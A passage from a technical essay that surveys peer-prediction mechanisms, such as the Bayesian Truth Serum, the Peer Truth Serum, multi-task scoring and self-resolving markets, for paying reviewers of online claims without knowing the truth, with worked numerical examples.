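if z = 0: [(1 − e⁺) S(q, 0) − e⁻ S(q, 1)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

In the running example e⁺ is 0.2 and e⁻ is 0.3, so the denominator is 0.5. The payment is 1.4 S(q, 1) − 0.4 S(q, 0) when the peer finds "supported" and 1.6 S(q, 0) − 0.6 S(q, 1) when the peer doesn't. If the claim is true, the peer finds "supported" with probability 0.8, and the expected payment is

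0.8 × [1.4 S(q, 1) − 0.4 S(q, 0)] + 0.2 × [1.6 S(q, 0) − 0.6 S(q, 1)] = S(q, 1)

because the S(q, 0) terms cancel. If the claim is false, the peer finds "supported" with probability 0.3, and this time the S(q, 1) terms cancel:

0.3 × [1.4 S(q, 1) − 0.4 S(q, 0)] + 0.7 × [1.6 S(q, 0) − 0.6 S(q, 1)] = S(q, 0)

On average, then, the reviewer earns exactly as much as if they were scored against the truth. With the Brier score, the exaggerated statement of 0.9 earns 1.31 if the peer finds "supported" and −0.29 if not, which averages 0.617 for our reviewer, the same as before. But the correction makes payments vary more. The gap between the two possible payments doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, and with error rates of 0.45 each it would be ten times the original gap.

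The platform still has to know the error rates, and Liu and colleagues show how to estimate them from the reports alone when reviewers examine many similar posts. The platform counts how often one reviewer finds "supported", how often two reviewers of the same post both do, and how often three do. In the running example these frequencies are 0.70, 0.53 and 0.415. They are consistent with only one pair of rates: reviewers find "supported" for 80% of one kind of claim and 30% of the other. (When reviewers state probabilities instead of findings, the mechanism first turns each into a yes or a no by a weighted coin toss.)

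The platform can't tell from the frequencies which kind of claim is true. As in the first section, a world of mostly false claims and easily fooled reviewers produces the same reports. Liu and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the platform knows whether more or fewer than half of the claims are true. If the platform gets that wrong, reviewers earn most by stating one minus the probability they believe. In the world of mostly false claims, a reviewer who finds "supported" believes the claim is true with probability 0.086 but would earn most by stating 0.914.

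Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough reviewers and posts, the mechanism is dominantly truthful, and that honesty pays strictly more than any other strategy if the others' reports carry some information. The proof assumes that the posts are alike before review, that each reviewer uses the same strategy on all of them, and that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth. The last assumption is the weakest for online content. Suppose every reviewer goes by an easily observed feature, such as a calm headline, and 70% of headlines are calm. Then all three frequencies are 0.70, and the equations return error rates of zero. The platform would conclude that its reviewers never err and would pay them for predicting whether headlines are calm.

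Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 existing sets of human judgments, from geopolitical forecasts to trivia. They scored each person without using the answers and compared the result with the person's true score. For the Brier and logarithmic rules, the correlation exceeded 0.8 in 9 of the 14 sets, compared with at most 6 for the best of four rival methods. This is good evidence that the method can measure accuracy. But nobody in those datasets was paid based on the method's scores, so the results provide little evidence of how people would behave if they were.

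### Predicting what a skilled group will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of other capable people. The hope, as the blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that if every team expects the others to strive for accuracy, they will all naturally converge on the most accurate answer.

How well this works depends on how much the other group knows. Suppose the reviewer who believes 0.533 must predict the probability a group will state after pooling its own independent findings. If the group is a single reviewer, the best prediction is 0.749, because that reviewer will probably find "supported" and doesn't know about the first reviewer's doubts. If the group pools 5 findings, the best prediction is 0.631, and with 20 findings it is 0.541. A well-informed group nearly always comes close to the truth, so predicting its answer is almost the same as predicting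 the truth. The less the group knows, the closer the best prediction is to what everybody believed at the start.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned forecasters either to this method or to a proper scoring rule based on actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. A second study applied the method to 13 COVID-19 policies, where nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise. The randomised comparison is the strongest evidence for any of the substitutes discussed here. But measuring accuracy required questions whose outcomes became known, and on such questions forecasters can safely assume that others are trying to be right. On a disputed political claim, they may expect others to follow their party, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for predicting that. The payment rule alone also doesn't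 prevent forecasters from settling on a convention, such as everyone saying 50%.

The existential risk tournament applied a version of this idea to questions too distant to score. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose view lies near the middle will predict the group well without special insight. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the low estimates are better. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes such measures as a supplement to accuracy scores, which is a more defensible use.

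### Markets that settle on their own last price

A prediction market normally waits for the event and pays traders according to what happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that never needs the event, and they mention misinformation on social media as a possible use. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier prices, and replace the current price with their own probability. After each trade the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

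r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

where q′ is the price the trader found, q the price the trader left, and r the final price. This is a logarithmic score for the improvement over the previous price, with r in place of the truth.

In the running example, the price starts at 0.8. The first trader finds "unsupported" and moves the price to 0.533. The second trader infers the first's finding from that move, also finds "unsupported", and moves the price to 0.246. The first trader earns 0.72 if the market closes at 0.10 and loses 0.34 if it closes at 0.95. Someone who leaves the price alone earns nothing, so traders can't profit by all repeating the same number, although doing so remains an equilibrium.

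The flat fee is meant to deter price manipulation. Later traders learn from earlier prices, so a trader might push the price too far in the hope of moving the final price too. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this is unprofitable if enough independent findings enter the market afterwards, because they reduce the false signal's effect on the final price. For reviewers like those in the running example, their formula requires 12 later traders. The market therefore pays its last 12 traders a flat fee, and random closing keeps them from knowing they are among the last. If the designer wants 20 scored traders on average, each trader has roughly a one in three chance of receiving the flat fee, which weakens the incentive to look.

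Honest trading is an equilibrium under these conditions. The proof assumes that all traders are rational, indifferent to risk and share a common prior. It also assumes that each possible finding leads to a different belief, that errors are independent given the truth, and that no finding is worthless or conclusive. The proof covers only traders who expect the others to be honest. If a trader expects later traders to believe a rumour, the trader profits by pushing the price towards it.

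Lehmann similarly objects that an ordinary prediction market settled on its final price is a bubble, because the asset has no value beyond what traders think of it. Lehmann does not count the one apparent success as evidence for self-resolving markets, because its traders believed that real outcomes would decide their pay. They bet on whether published studies would replicate, but the replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices, which turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. Srinivasan and colleagues report no trial of their own design and call empirical tests the most important next step.

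## Scoring one answer against other people's answers

Traders in a self-resolving market state probabilities and can see every earlier price. Most reviewers will just read a post, click "supported" or "unsupported", and leave. The mechanisms in this section use that click and, in some cases, the answer to one further question. They pay each reviewer based on how their click compares with other reviewers' clicks on the same post.

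### Paying for agreement

The simplest comparison is output agreement, which pays a reviewer a fixed sum if their answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer and nothing otherwise. In the running example it penalises dissent, because a reviewer who finds "unsupported" still thinks a peer is more likely to find "supported". If a match pays a dollar, that reviewer earns an average of 43.3 cents by honestly answering "unsupported" and 56.7 cents by dishonestly answering "supported".

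If every dissenter reasons this way, every post is rated "supported", and the platform never learns which posts two reviewers independently found a problem with. Reviewers also have no incentive to read the posts. When the other reviewers are honest, an honest reviewer matches a peer 66% of the time, while someone who clicks "supported" on everything matches 70% of the time.

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) shows that for output agreement to work, reporters must consider whatever they find to be the most likely finding for a peer too. Two people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment satisfy this condition. A customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation may not, because they may suspect they got a bad sample. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett,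 2016) likewise notes that people can learn something from their own finding and still expect to be in the minority. Output agreement is therefore least reliable when a false claim looks respectable, which is when a platform most needs dissent.

### Scoring the prediction an answer implies

A finding of "unsupported" lowers the chance that a peer finds "supported", from 0.70 to 0.567. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser based a payment on that change in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), and the version published in 2005 gave peer prediction its name.

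Under their method, the reviewer only clicks an answer. The platform uses that answer to calculate the chance that a peer answers "supported". It treats this number as the reviewer's forecast of one particular peer's answer and scores it with a proper scoring rule. With the Brier score, the payments are as follows.

| Reviewer's answer | Implied forecast | Payment if the peer says "supported" | Payment if the peer says "unsupported" |
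|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 0.757 | 0.941 | 0.427 |
| "Unsupported" | 0.567 | 0.812 | 0.679 |

For the reviewer who found "unsupported", honesty earns

0.567 × 0.812 + 0.433 × 0.679 = 0.754

and lying earns

0.567 × 0.941 + 0.433 × 0.427 = 0.718

As with any Brier score, the loss from lying is the squared distance between the two forecasts, (0.757 − 0.567)² = 0.036. The reviewer who found "supported" would lose the same amount by lying. Honesty is therefore everyone's unique best reply to honest peers, which makes it an equilibrium. But Jurca and Faltings report that every two-answer scheme of this kind that uses a single peer also has a dishonest equilibrium with a higher payoff.

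Reading changes the reviewer's answer only in the 30% of cases where the finding is "unsupported", so it adds only 0.3 × 0.036 to the expected reward, or about 1.1 cents when each post pays up to a dollar. Reading would add 3 cents if the same reviewer's probability were scored against the truth.

Miller and colleagues propose scaling up the payments until they compensate reviewers for their effort. A platform can first lower the payments without changing the incentives by subtracting any amount that depends only on the peer's answer, since the reviewer can't affect that amount. Subtracting the smaller payment in each column leaves 0.129 for a match on "supported", 0.252 for a match on "unsupported" and nothing for a mismatch. With two possible answers, the method therefore amounts to output agreement with a different payment for each match. Jurca and Faltings set such payments directly in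 their plumber example, where matching on a complaint pays $2.62 and matching on praise pays $1.54. In the running example, a reviewer whose peer is honest does best by being honest too if a match on "unsupported" pays between 1.31 and 3.12 times as much as a match on "supported". Ordinary output agreement fails because it pays the same for both matches, a ratio of 1.

If reading a post carefully costs a reviewer ten cents' worth of time, the prices have to rise to about $1.18 and $2.32. The average payment is then 93 cents a post, most of which the reviewer could have collected without reading anything. Miller and colleagues also suggest raising payments to offset conflicts of interest, which costs more in this example. If clicking "supported" on a friend's post is worth a dollar to the reviewer, a match on "unsupported" must pay about $6.95 to make honest reporting the better choice.

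They also deal with several practical difficulties:

- Chance affects a payment that depends on one peer. Scoring each reviewer against several peers and paying the average reduces that luck, though the risk that comes from not knowing the truth remains.
- If reviewers answer in turn and the platform scores each against the next, the last reviewer has no incentive to make an effort. The one before can foresee this, and the incentive unravels back to the start. The platform can prevent the unraveling by keeping the last three answers secret and scoring those reviewers against each other in a ring.
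- With at least three reviewers, the platform can fund each payment from another reviewer's account and so balance its budget. Some reviewers will then lose money, so it must collect a deposit first.

### What the platform must know

All these payments depend on the platform knowing the probabilities in the example. If it wrongly believes that only half of such claims are true, it will translate "supported" into a forecast of 0.664 and "unsupported" into 0.411. The dissenter's real expectation of 0.567 is closer to 0.664, so the dissenter earns more by clicking "supported".

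Miller and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities from past ratings, by counting how many earlier products drew 10% favourable ratings, how many drew 20%, and so on. That seems workable for routine content, but a breaking story may resemble nothing in the records, and early rewards matter most for such stories. Where reviewers know something about the probabilities that the platform doesn't, Miller and colleagues would ask them to report it separately, preferably before they see the item.

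No cleverer formula can remove the need for this knowledge if reviewers submit nothing but an answer. Imagine two communities. Members of the first believe that 80% of claims are true, as in the running example, while members of the second believe that only 30% are. A member of the first who finds "unsupported" ends up at 0.533. A member of the second who finds "supported" also ends up at 0.533:

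(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.533

Both expect a peer to find "supported" with probability 0.567. A payment rule that ignores which community they come from therefore gives them the same expected payment for each answer, so they have the same best answer. Their findings are opposite, so one of them must lie to give it. Faltings and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a designer must either know something about people's beliefs or ask them for more than the answer.

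### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), published in 2004, each reviewer gives their own answer and also predicts the share of reviewers who will answer "supported". The payment has two parts. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) restates them for use as a training reward for language models.

The information score depends on the answer:

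ln (actual share giving that answer / average predicted share for that answer)

The average is geometric, which means averaging the logarithms of the predictions and then exponentiating the result. The score is positive when the answer is more common than reviewers predicted and negative when it is less common.

The prediction score depends on the prediction. If a share x of reviewers answer "supported" and the reviewer predicted y, it is

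x ln(y / x) + (1 − x) ln((1 − y) / (1 − x))

This is a logarithmic scoring rule with the crowd's answers as the outcome. The score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other, so a reviewer does best by predicting honestly.

The information score favours honesty because people with different findings make different predictions. A reviewer who finds "unsupported" expects 43.3% of the others to agree, but knows that those who find "supported" will predict only 24.3% for "unsupported". The reviewer therefore expects the average prediction to be about 32.5%, and expects "unsupported" to be more common than that, though probably still the minority answer. Each reviewer can reason the same way about their own finding.

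The scores are easy to calculate for a very large crowd. If the claim is true, 80% of honest reviewers answer "supported" and predict 0.757, while 20% answer "unsupported" and predict 0.567. If the claim is false, the proportions are 30% and 70%.

| Claim | Share answering "supported" | Average predicted share | Score for "supported" | Score for "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.80 | 0.715 | 0.113 | −0.310 |
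| False | 0.30 | 0.618 | −0.723 | 0.653 |

A reviewer who found "unsupported" gives the claim a 0.533 probability of being true. Honesty therefore earns

0.533 × (−0.310) + 0.467 × 0.653 = 0.14

and lying earns

0.533 × 0.113 + 0.467 × (−0.723) = −0.28

For a reviewer who found "supported", honesty earns 0.04 and lying −0.23.

The platform computed all this from the reports, without needing to know how often claims are true or how often reviewers err, because the predictions already reflect reviewers' beliefs about both. In the two communities described above, the dissenter and the believer would both predict 0.567, but their neighbours would predict differently, and the information score depends on the neighbours' predictions.

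BTS also rewards reviewers for reading. When the two scores count equally, the payments add up to zero, as Mytsyk and colleagues note, so honest reviewers average zero. A reviewer who reads nothing, clicks "supported" and predicts 70% averages −0.14. The platform can add a constant so that honest reviewers earn something.

Prelec's guarantee depends on having many respondents. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that it can fail with three, and it does fail in the running example. In the version for small groups, each comparison leaves out two of the reviewers, so with three only one remains. The formula also smooths the shares to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. "Supported" gets a share of two-thirds if the remaining reviewer chose it and one-third if not, and "unsupported" gets the rest. If the remaining reviewer says "supported",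 "unsupported" gets one-third, which is above the 24.3% that this reviewer predicted for it. If the remaining reviewer says "unsupported", it gets two-thirds, which is above the predicted 43.3%. "Unsupported" therefore always looks surprisingly common. A reviewer who found "supported" expects an information score of −0.23 per comparison for saying so and 0.34 for lying.

A larger group solves this problem, but the size needed depends on the prior, which the platform doesn't know. Large groups are also scarce, as the shortage of votes on X's health notes suggests.

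The common prior assumption is harder to satisfy. The platform can use BTS without knowing the prior, but the reviewers must share one. Suppose a single sceptic from the second community joins reviewers from the first. The sceptic starts at 0.3, finds "supported", and moves to 0.533. A dissenter holds the same belief, so a sceptic who understands how the others think also expects a score of 0.14 for "unsupported" and −0.28 for "supported". BTS therefore gives this reviewer an incentive to misreport the finding. People start with different opinions about political claims, so I expect this failure to be common there.

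### A version for groups of three

Witkowski and Parkes's Robust BTS keeps the two reports but needs only three reviewers. To pay the first reviewer, the platform moves the second reviewer's prediction toward the first reviewer's answer, then scores the result against the third reviewer's answer.

Let y be the second reviewer's prediction that a peer says "supported", and let d be the smaller of y and 1 − y. The adjusted prediction is

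y + d if the first reviewer says "supported"

y − d if the first reviewer says "unsupported"

The first reviewer receives the Brier score of this adjusted prediction plus the Brier score of their own prediction, both measured against the third reviewer's answer. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so nobody owes money, and a prediction of 0% or 100% no longer risks an infinite penalty.

Take the reviewer who found "unsupported". The second reviewer's finding could be either of two things.

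| Second reviewer found | Their prediction | Adjusted by "supported" | Adjusted by "unsupported" | What the first reviewer would believe, knowing both findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | 0.757 | 1.000 | 0.514 | 0.676 |
| "Unsupported" | 0.567 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 0.423 |

In both rows, the honest answer moves the prediction closer to the value in the last column than the dishonest answer does. Under the Brier score, the closer prediction always earns more. The logarithmic score lacks this property, so it can't replace the Brier score here. Averaged over the two rows, the honest answer earns 0.719 and the dishonest one 0.567.

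The general proof works the same way. The second reviewer's prediction rests on one finding. If the first reviewer knew both that finding and their own, their belief would be higher than the prediction when their own finding was "supported" and lower when it was "unsupported". The two adjusted predictions are equally far above and below the original, so the one produced by an honest report is always closer to that belief.

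Robust BTS works with small groups, but only for questions with two possible answers. Reviewers must still share a prior and estimate a percentage, which some will find harder than judging the post. Reading the post adds about 5.3 cents to a reviewer's pay if the two parts of the payment together come to at most two dollars. A platform can also pay reviewers three at a time and publish their answers straight away, whereas under the original BTS it has to withhold every answer until the whole crowd has reported.

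### Paying more for rare answers

The Peer Truth Serum goes back to a single click. Faltings and colleagues keep a public record of how often reporters have given each answer, and they pay for a match in inverse proportion to that frequency. If R is the recorded share of the answer given, the payment is

C / R for a match with the peer, and nothing for a mismatch

where C is a constant that sets the scale. Suppose "supported" makes up 70% of the record and C is 30 cents. Matching on "supported" then pays 43 cents and matching on "unsupported" pays a dollar. The reviewer who found "unsupported" expects 0.433 × $1, or 43 cents, for honesty and 0.567 × 43, or 24 cents, for lying. The reviewer who found "supported" expects 32 cents for honesty and 24 for lying.

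Faltings and colleagues call these prices arbitrage-free because somebody who knows only the public record expects the same payment, here 30 cents, from every answer. If the platform deducts that amount from everyone, people who haven't read the post earn nothing on average. Reading it adds 5.7 cents when the top payment is a dollar. If reading costs ten cents, an average payment of 62.5 cents a post, before any deduction, is enough to cover it, compared with 93 cents under the unequal prices derived from the Brier score.

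Reviewers can change their beliefs by different amounts after seeing the same thing, as long as each finding raises the probability that a peer finds the same by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other finding. After a reviewer finds "unsupported", the chance that a peer finds the same rises from 0.30 to 0.433, a factor of 1.44, while the chance of "supported" is multiplied by 0.81. With two possible answers, the condition holds whenever reviewers' findings are positively correlated, but with three it may fail. For example, finding a post "misleading" might raise the chance that a peer calls it "false" by a larger factor than the chance that a peer calls it "misleading". The reviewer would then earn more by answering "false".

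The Peer Truth Serum gives up honesty whenever the public record is far from what reviewers believe. In the running example, the record for "supported" has to lie between 0.567 and 0.757:

- Below 0.567, "supported" pays so well that everybody reports it.
- Between 0.567 and 0.757, everybody reports honestly.
- Above 0.757, "unsupported" pays so well that everybody reports that instead.

A new platform with no history might start the record at 0.5. Both answers then pay the same for a match, as in output agreement, so dissenters click "supported". Faltings and colleagues call such lies "helpful" because they push the record up towards the 0.70 that reviewers expect. Once the record passes 0.567, honesty becomes an equilibrium. If the reviewers' shared beliefs are more accurate than the record, the record eventually converges on the true frequencies. That is good enough for a poll or a map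 of air pollution, where the goal is an accurate aggregate. It helps much less with a post that has five reviewers, because all of them may have answered while the record was still wrong.

Radanovic and Faltings propose a mechanism that searches for a record that works. It tries different values of R on successive groups of reporters and favours the values that produce the most disagreement, because everybody gives the same answer in the dishonest phases. They prove that the expected number of dishonest reports then grows only logarithmically with the number of reporters, and that no scheme with equally little knowledge can do better. The mechanism still needs thousands of similar reports to make the early lies negligible.

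### The reviewer who knows better

When one reviewer has correct information that nobody else has, the mechanisms reward that reviewer only if the information helps predict what others will find.

Even output agreement sometimes rewards the honest answer. A reviewer who knows that an ordinary claim is false expects only 30% of peers to find it "supported", because their findings, though unreliable, correlate with the truth. The honest answer is then also the likely majority answer.

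The difficult case is a falsehood that others can't detect. Suppose the post rests on a forged document, and one reviewer knows it is forged because they work in the office that supposedly issued it. The forgery looks like good evidence to everyone else, so 80% of them find the claim "supported", as they would if it were true, and the insider knows this. The table gives the insider's expected score for each answer, using the running example's numbers and, for the Peer Truth Serum, a public record of 0.70 and C = 1. For the two versions of BTS, it gives only the information score.

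| Mechanism | Lying ("supported") | Honesty ("unsupported") | Share of reviewers who must know before honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.80 | 0.20 | 37.5% |
| 2005 method, Brier score | 0.84 | 0.79 | 17.3% |
| BTS, large crowd | 0.11 | −0.31 | 9.5% |
| Robust BTS | 0.80 | 0.69 | 12.7% |
| Peer Truth Serum | 1.14 | 0.67 | 12.5% |

All five mechanisms reward the insider for lying. Under BTS, the insider does best by answering "supported" and predicting that 80% will agree, which earns the highest possible prediction score. The platform then gets an accurate forecast of how many people will answer "supported", but no warning that this answer is wrong.

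The last column assumes that several reviewers know about the forgery, that the other informed reviewers answer honestly, and that everyone else answers and predicts as usual. If a share m of reviewers know, the share answering "unsupported" is 0.2 + 0.8m. This share must exceed one half under output agreement, but only about 28% under BTS, because ordinary reviewers predicted so few "unsupported" answers. So the more elaborate mechanisms protect an informed minority, and BTS protects the smallest one. But none of them protects a reviewer who alone knows about the forgery, and a post is often worth publishing because its author knows something others don't.

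The Peer Truth Serum's result would change slightly if the record came from a long run of answers about this same post. The record would then be near 0.80, and both answers would earn the insider the same amount, so the insider would have no incentive to choose between lying and telling the truth.

Miller and colleagues recognise this problem and compare it with Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", employees who have their own view of a project and some idea of what the boss will think. They note that no scoring function can extract the employee's own view from a single report. Their best remedy is to ask separate questions, so that nothing else a reporter knows helps predict a peer's answer to any of them. For example, a restaurant critic would rate the food, the decor and the service separately, and each member of a review panel of economists and computer scientists would rate a proposal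 from both points of view. This helps when at least two people can answer each question. But only one person would know where the document came from, so the platform would have nobody to compare that answer with.

The insider could instead publish the evidence before the peer answers. Under the 2005 method, a 17.3% chance of convincing the peer would be enough for the insider to earn more by being honest. But the payment would then depend on whether the evidence convinces the peer, so a fabricated rebuttal of a genuine document would earn just as much if it convinced the peer equally often.

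## Scoring many answers by the information they share

A mechanism that scores one post at a time needs an estimate of how common each answer usually is. The 2005 method gets this estimate from the platform's knowledge, the Bayesian Truth Serum from reviewers' predictions, and the Peer Truth Serum from a public record. A multi-task mechanism gets it from the same two reviewers' answers to other posts.

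### Agreement beyond chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a scoring rule that gives a reviewer one point if a peer gave the same answer to the same post. The platform then compares the reviewer's answer to a second post with the peer's answer to a third, and deducts a point if they match.

Honest reviewers in the running example agree on the same post 66% of the time. Their findings on different posts are independent, so there they agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The expected score is

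0.66 − 0.58 = 0.08

If everyone always says "supported", their answers match whether they reviewed the same post or different ones, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Reviewers who answer "supported" at random 70% of the time score 0.58 − 0.58 = 0 on average. Lazy agreement is still an equilibrium, but it no longer earns a positive score. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium rewards anyone more than the one in which all reviewers make a full effort and report honestly, even if some are more skilled than others.

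The deduction also protects dissenters. Each answer can earn a point on its own post and is used once in a deduction elsewhere, so its expected deduction is the overall share of peers who give that answer. A reviewer who finds "unsupported" expects 0.433 − 0.30 = 0.13 for saying so and 0.567 − 0.70 = −0.13 for lying. The insider who alone knows about a forged document still does better by lying, because 80% of peers will call that post "supported", compared with 70% for posts in general. As with the Peer Truth Serum, the insider does better by telling the truth only if more than 12.5% of reviewers know about the forgery.

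The scheme can be cheap because reviewers who don't read the posts earn nothing on average. If reading a post costs ten cents, a point must be worth $1.25 for honest reviewers to average that much per post. But they lose money on many posts, and even after 100 posts an honest reviewer has roughly a one in ten chance of being in debt. Adding $1.25 to every payment would prevent debts but raise the average payment to $1.35.

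The expected score also depends heavily on the posts. It equals twice the share of true claims, times the share of false claims, times the square of the gap between the rates at which reviewers find true and false claims "supported".

| Kind of post | Claims that are true | "Supported" if true | "Supported" if false | Expected score | Value of a point needed to cover ten cents of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
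| Running example | 80% | 80% | 30% | 0.080 | $1.25 |
| Falsehoods are rare | 98% | 80% | 30% | 0.010 | $10.20 |
| Claims are hard to judge | 80% | 60% | 50% | 0.003 | $31.25 |

If every point were worth the same, reviewers would read the easy posts and guess at the hard ones. To get careful work on difficult claims, a platform must pay more per point for them, so it must know in advance which claims are difficult.

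Mixing topics causes a different problem. The guarantees assume that nothing distinguishes the posts before anyone reads them. Suppose half the posts are about the weather and half are celebrity gossip, and both reviewers mark all the weather posts "supported" and all the gossip "unsupported" without reading them. They agree on every post but on only half of the comparisons between different posts, so they score 0.5, about six times as much as honest reviewers in the running example. The platform can prevent this by comparing posts only within a topic, but reviewers could do the same thing with any other signal they can both see without reading the posts.

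### More than two answers

With three or more answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can reward people for blurring distinctions. Suppose reviewers can answer "supported", "misleading" or "false". The table shows how much more often each pair of findings occurs on the same post than on different posts. (The two reviewers find "supported" 60% of the time and each other answer 20% of the time.)

| | Peer: "supported" | Peer: "misleading" | Peer: "false" |
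|---|---|---|---|
| "Supported" | +0.09 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| "Misleading" | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| "False" | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

Honest reviewers score 0.14, the sum of the diagonal entries. If both say "false" whenever they find either "misleading" or "false", their score also includes the two positive off-diagonal entries and rises to 0.18.

The Correlated Agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues removes this temptation by counting two answers as a match whenever the table's entry for that pair is positive. "Misleading" and "false" now match each other, so honest reviewers score 0.18 too. No pair of strategies can score higher, because every score is a sum over some selection of the table's entries, and honest reporting includes all the positive entries and none of the negative ones. A reviewer who always gives the same answer scores zero, because the sum then covers whole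 columns, each of which adds up to zero.

In this example, reviewers who merge "misleading" and "false" score exactly as well as honest ones, so the platform can't rely on them to distinguish the two. The guarantee, which Shnayder and colleagues call informed truthfulness, is that no strategy scores higher than honesty and every strategy that ignores the findings scores lower. Other informed strategies may tie with honesty.

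Such overlaps are common. The same authors examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other's work on 104 questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's condition for their rule to be safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Neighbouring grades tended to go together, so if one student gave a 2, another was more likely to give the same work a 3.

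*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) describes a version of Correlated Agreement that needs only two people and two tasks, but the designer must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. Those pairs may vary by topic. Reviewers of satire might waver between "supported" and "misleading", while reviewers of medical claims waver between "misleading" and "false". Shnayder and colleagues show how to learn these correlations from the reports by using one half of the posts to set the scoring for the other. The number of posts required grows with the cube of the number of answers and quadruples when the permitted error is halved, so this approach works for large topics but not for breaking stories.

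### Why distortion cannot add information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why schemes of this kind work. It proposes paying each person the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports tells about the other. The measure must satisfy the data processing inequality, which means that a person can't make their own finding more informative about someone else's report by altering it in any way, including blurring it or adding randomness.

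A reporting strategy transforms the reviewer's own finding into a report. An honest report conveys everything the reviewer knows about the peer's answer, and any other report conveys the same information or less. So if pay rises with information, distorting the report can't raise the reviewer's pay. This holds whatever strategy the peer uses, because the reviewer is paid for information about the peer's report, even if that report is distorted.

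In the running example, both reviewers find "supported" on 53% of posts and both find "unsupported" on 13%. They disagree in each of the two possible ways on 17%. Mutual information by Claude Shannon's standard measure is 0.0175, using natural logarithms. If one reviewer changes half of their "unsupported" findings to "supported", this falls to 0.0071, and if they always say "supported", it is zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score also falls, from 0.08 to 0.04 and then to zero. For two positively correlated answers, this score is itself a measure of mutual information.

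Swapping the labels loses no information, so a reviewer who always swaps "supported" and "unsupported" receives the same pay as an honest one. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful mechanism can always pay honesty strictly more than a consistent relabelling by everyone, unless it uses some knowledge of the prior or collects more than the answers. The platform must learn from another source which label means what.

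In practice, the platform must estimate mutual information from a limited number of reports. Small samples can look correlated by chance, so someone who answers at random would often seem informative and get paid. Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this problem by assuming an unlimited supply of similar questions.

### The determinant mechanism

Kong found a measure that four posts are enough to estimate without bias when there are two possible answers. It is based on the determinant of the table of joint findings. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc. In the running example the table is

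| | Peer: "supported" | Peer: "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: "supported" | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Reviewer: "unsupported" | 0.17 | 0.13 |

and its determinant is 0.53 × 0.13 − 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.04. If the reports were unrelated, the two rows would be proportional and the determinant would be zero.

To calculate a payment, the platform takes four posts that both reviewers have answered and splits them into two pairs. For each pair it fills in the same kind of table with counts and computes the determinant:

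- It is 1 if both reviewers called one post "supported" and both called the other "unsupported".
- It is −1 if they gave opposite answers to each other on both posts and each reviewer used both answers.
- It is 0 in every other case.

The payment is the product of the two determinants. Each has an expected value of 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, and the pairs are independent, so the expected payment for honest reviewers is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064.

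Distorting reports multiplies the determinant of the joint table by a number between −1 and 1. The reviewer who changes half of their "unsupported" findings multiplies it by 0.5, which cuts the expected payment to a quarter because the payment uses the determinant's square. Squaring also removes the minus sign that swapping the labels would produce.

After only four posts, the expected payment is exactly proportional to the squared determinant, which reviewers can't raise by distorting their answers, so the mechanism is dominantly truthful with finitely many tasks. The platform doesn't have to know how often claims are true or how skilled the reviewers are. Kong's *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) adds a requirement to the definition of dominant truthfulness: when the other reviewers are honest, honest answers must pay strictly more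 than uninformative ones.

The payments resemble a lottery. Reading four posts at ten cents each costs 40 cents, so the top prize must be 0.40 / 0.0064 = $62.50, and reviewers will sometimes owe that much. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, derive the version with the least variation, which ignores the order of the posts. Scaled to cover the same cost, it works as follows:

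| Pattern over four posts | Payment | How often it occurs with honest reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewers agree on all four, with two of each answer | $41.67 | 2.8% |
| They disagree on all four, with two of each kind of disagreement | $41.67 | 0.5% |
| All four combinations of answers occur once | −$20.83 | 4.8% |
| Anything else | 0 | 91.9% |

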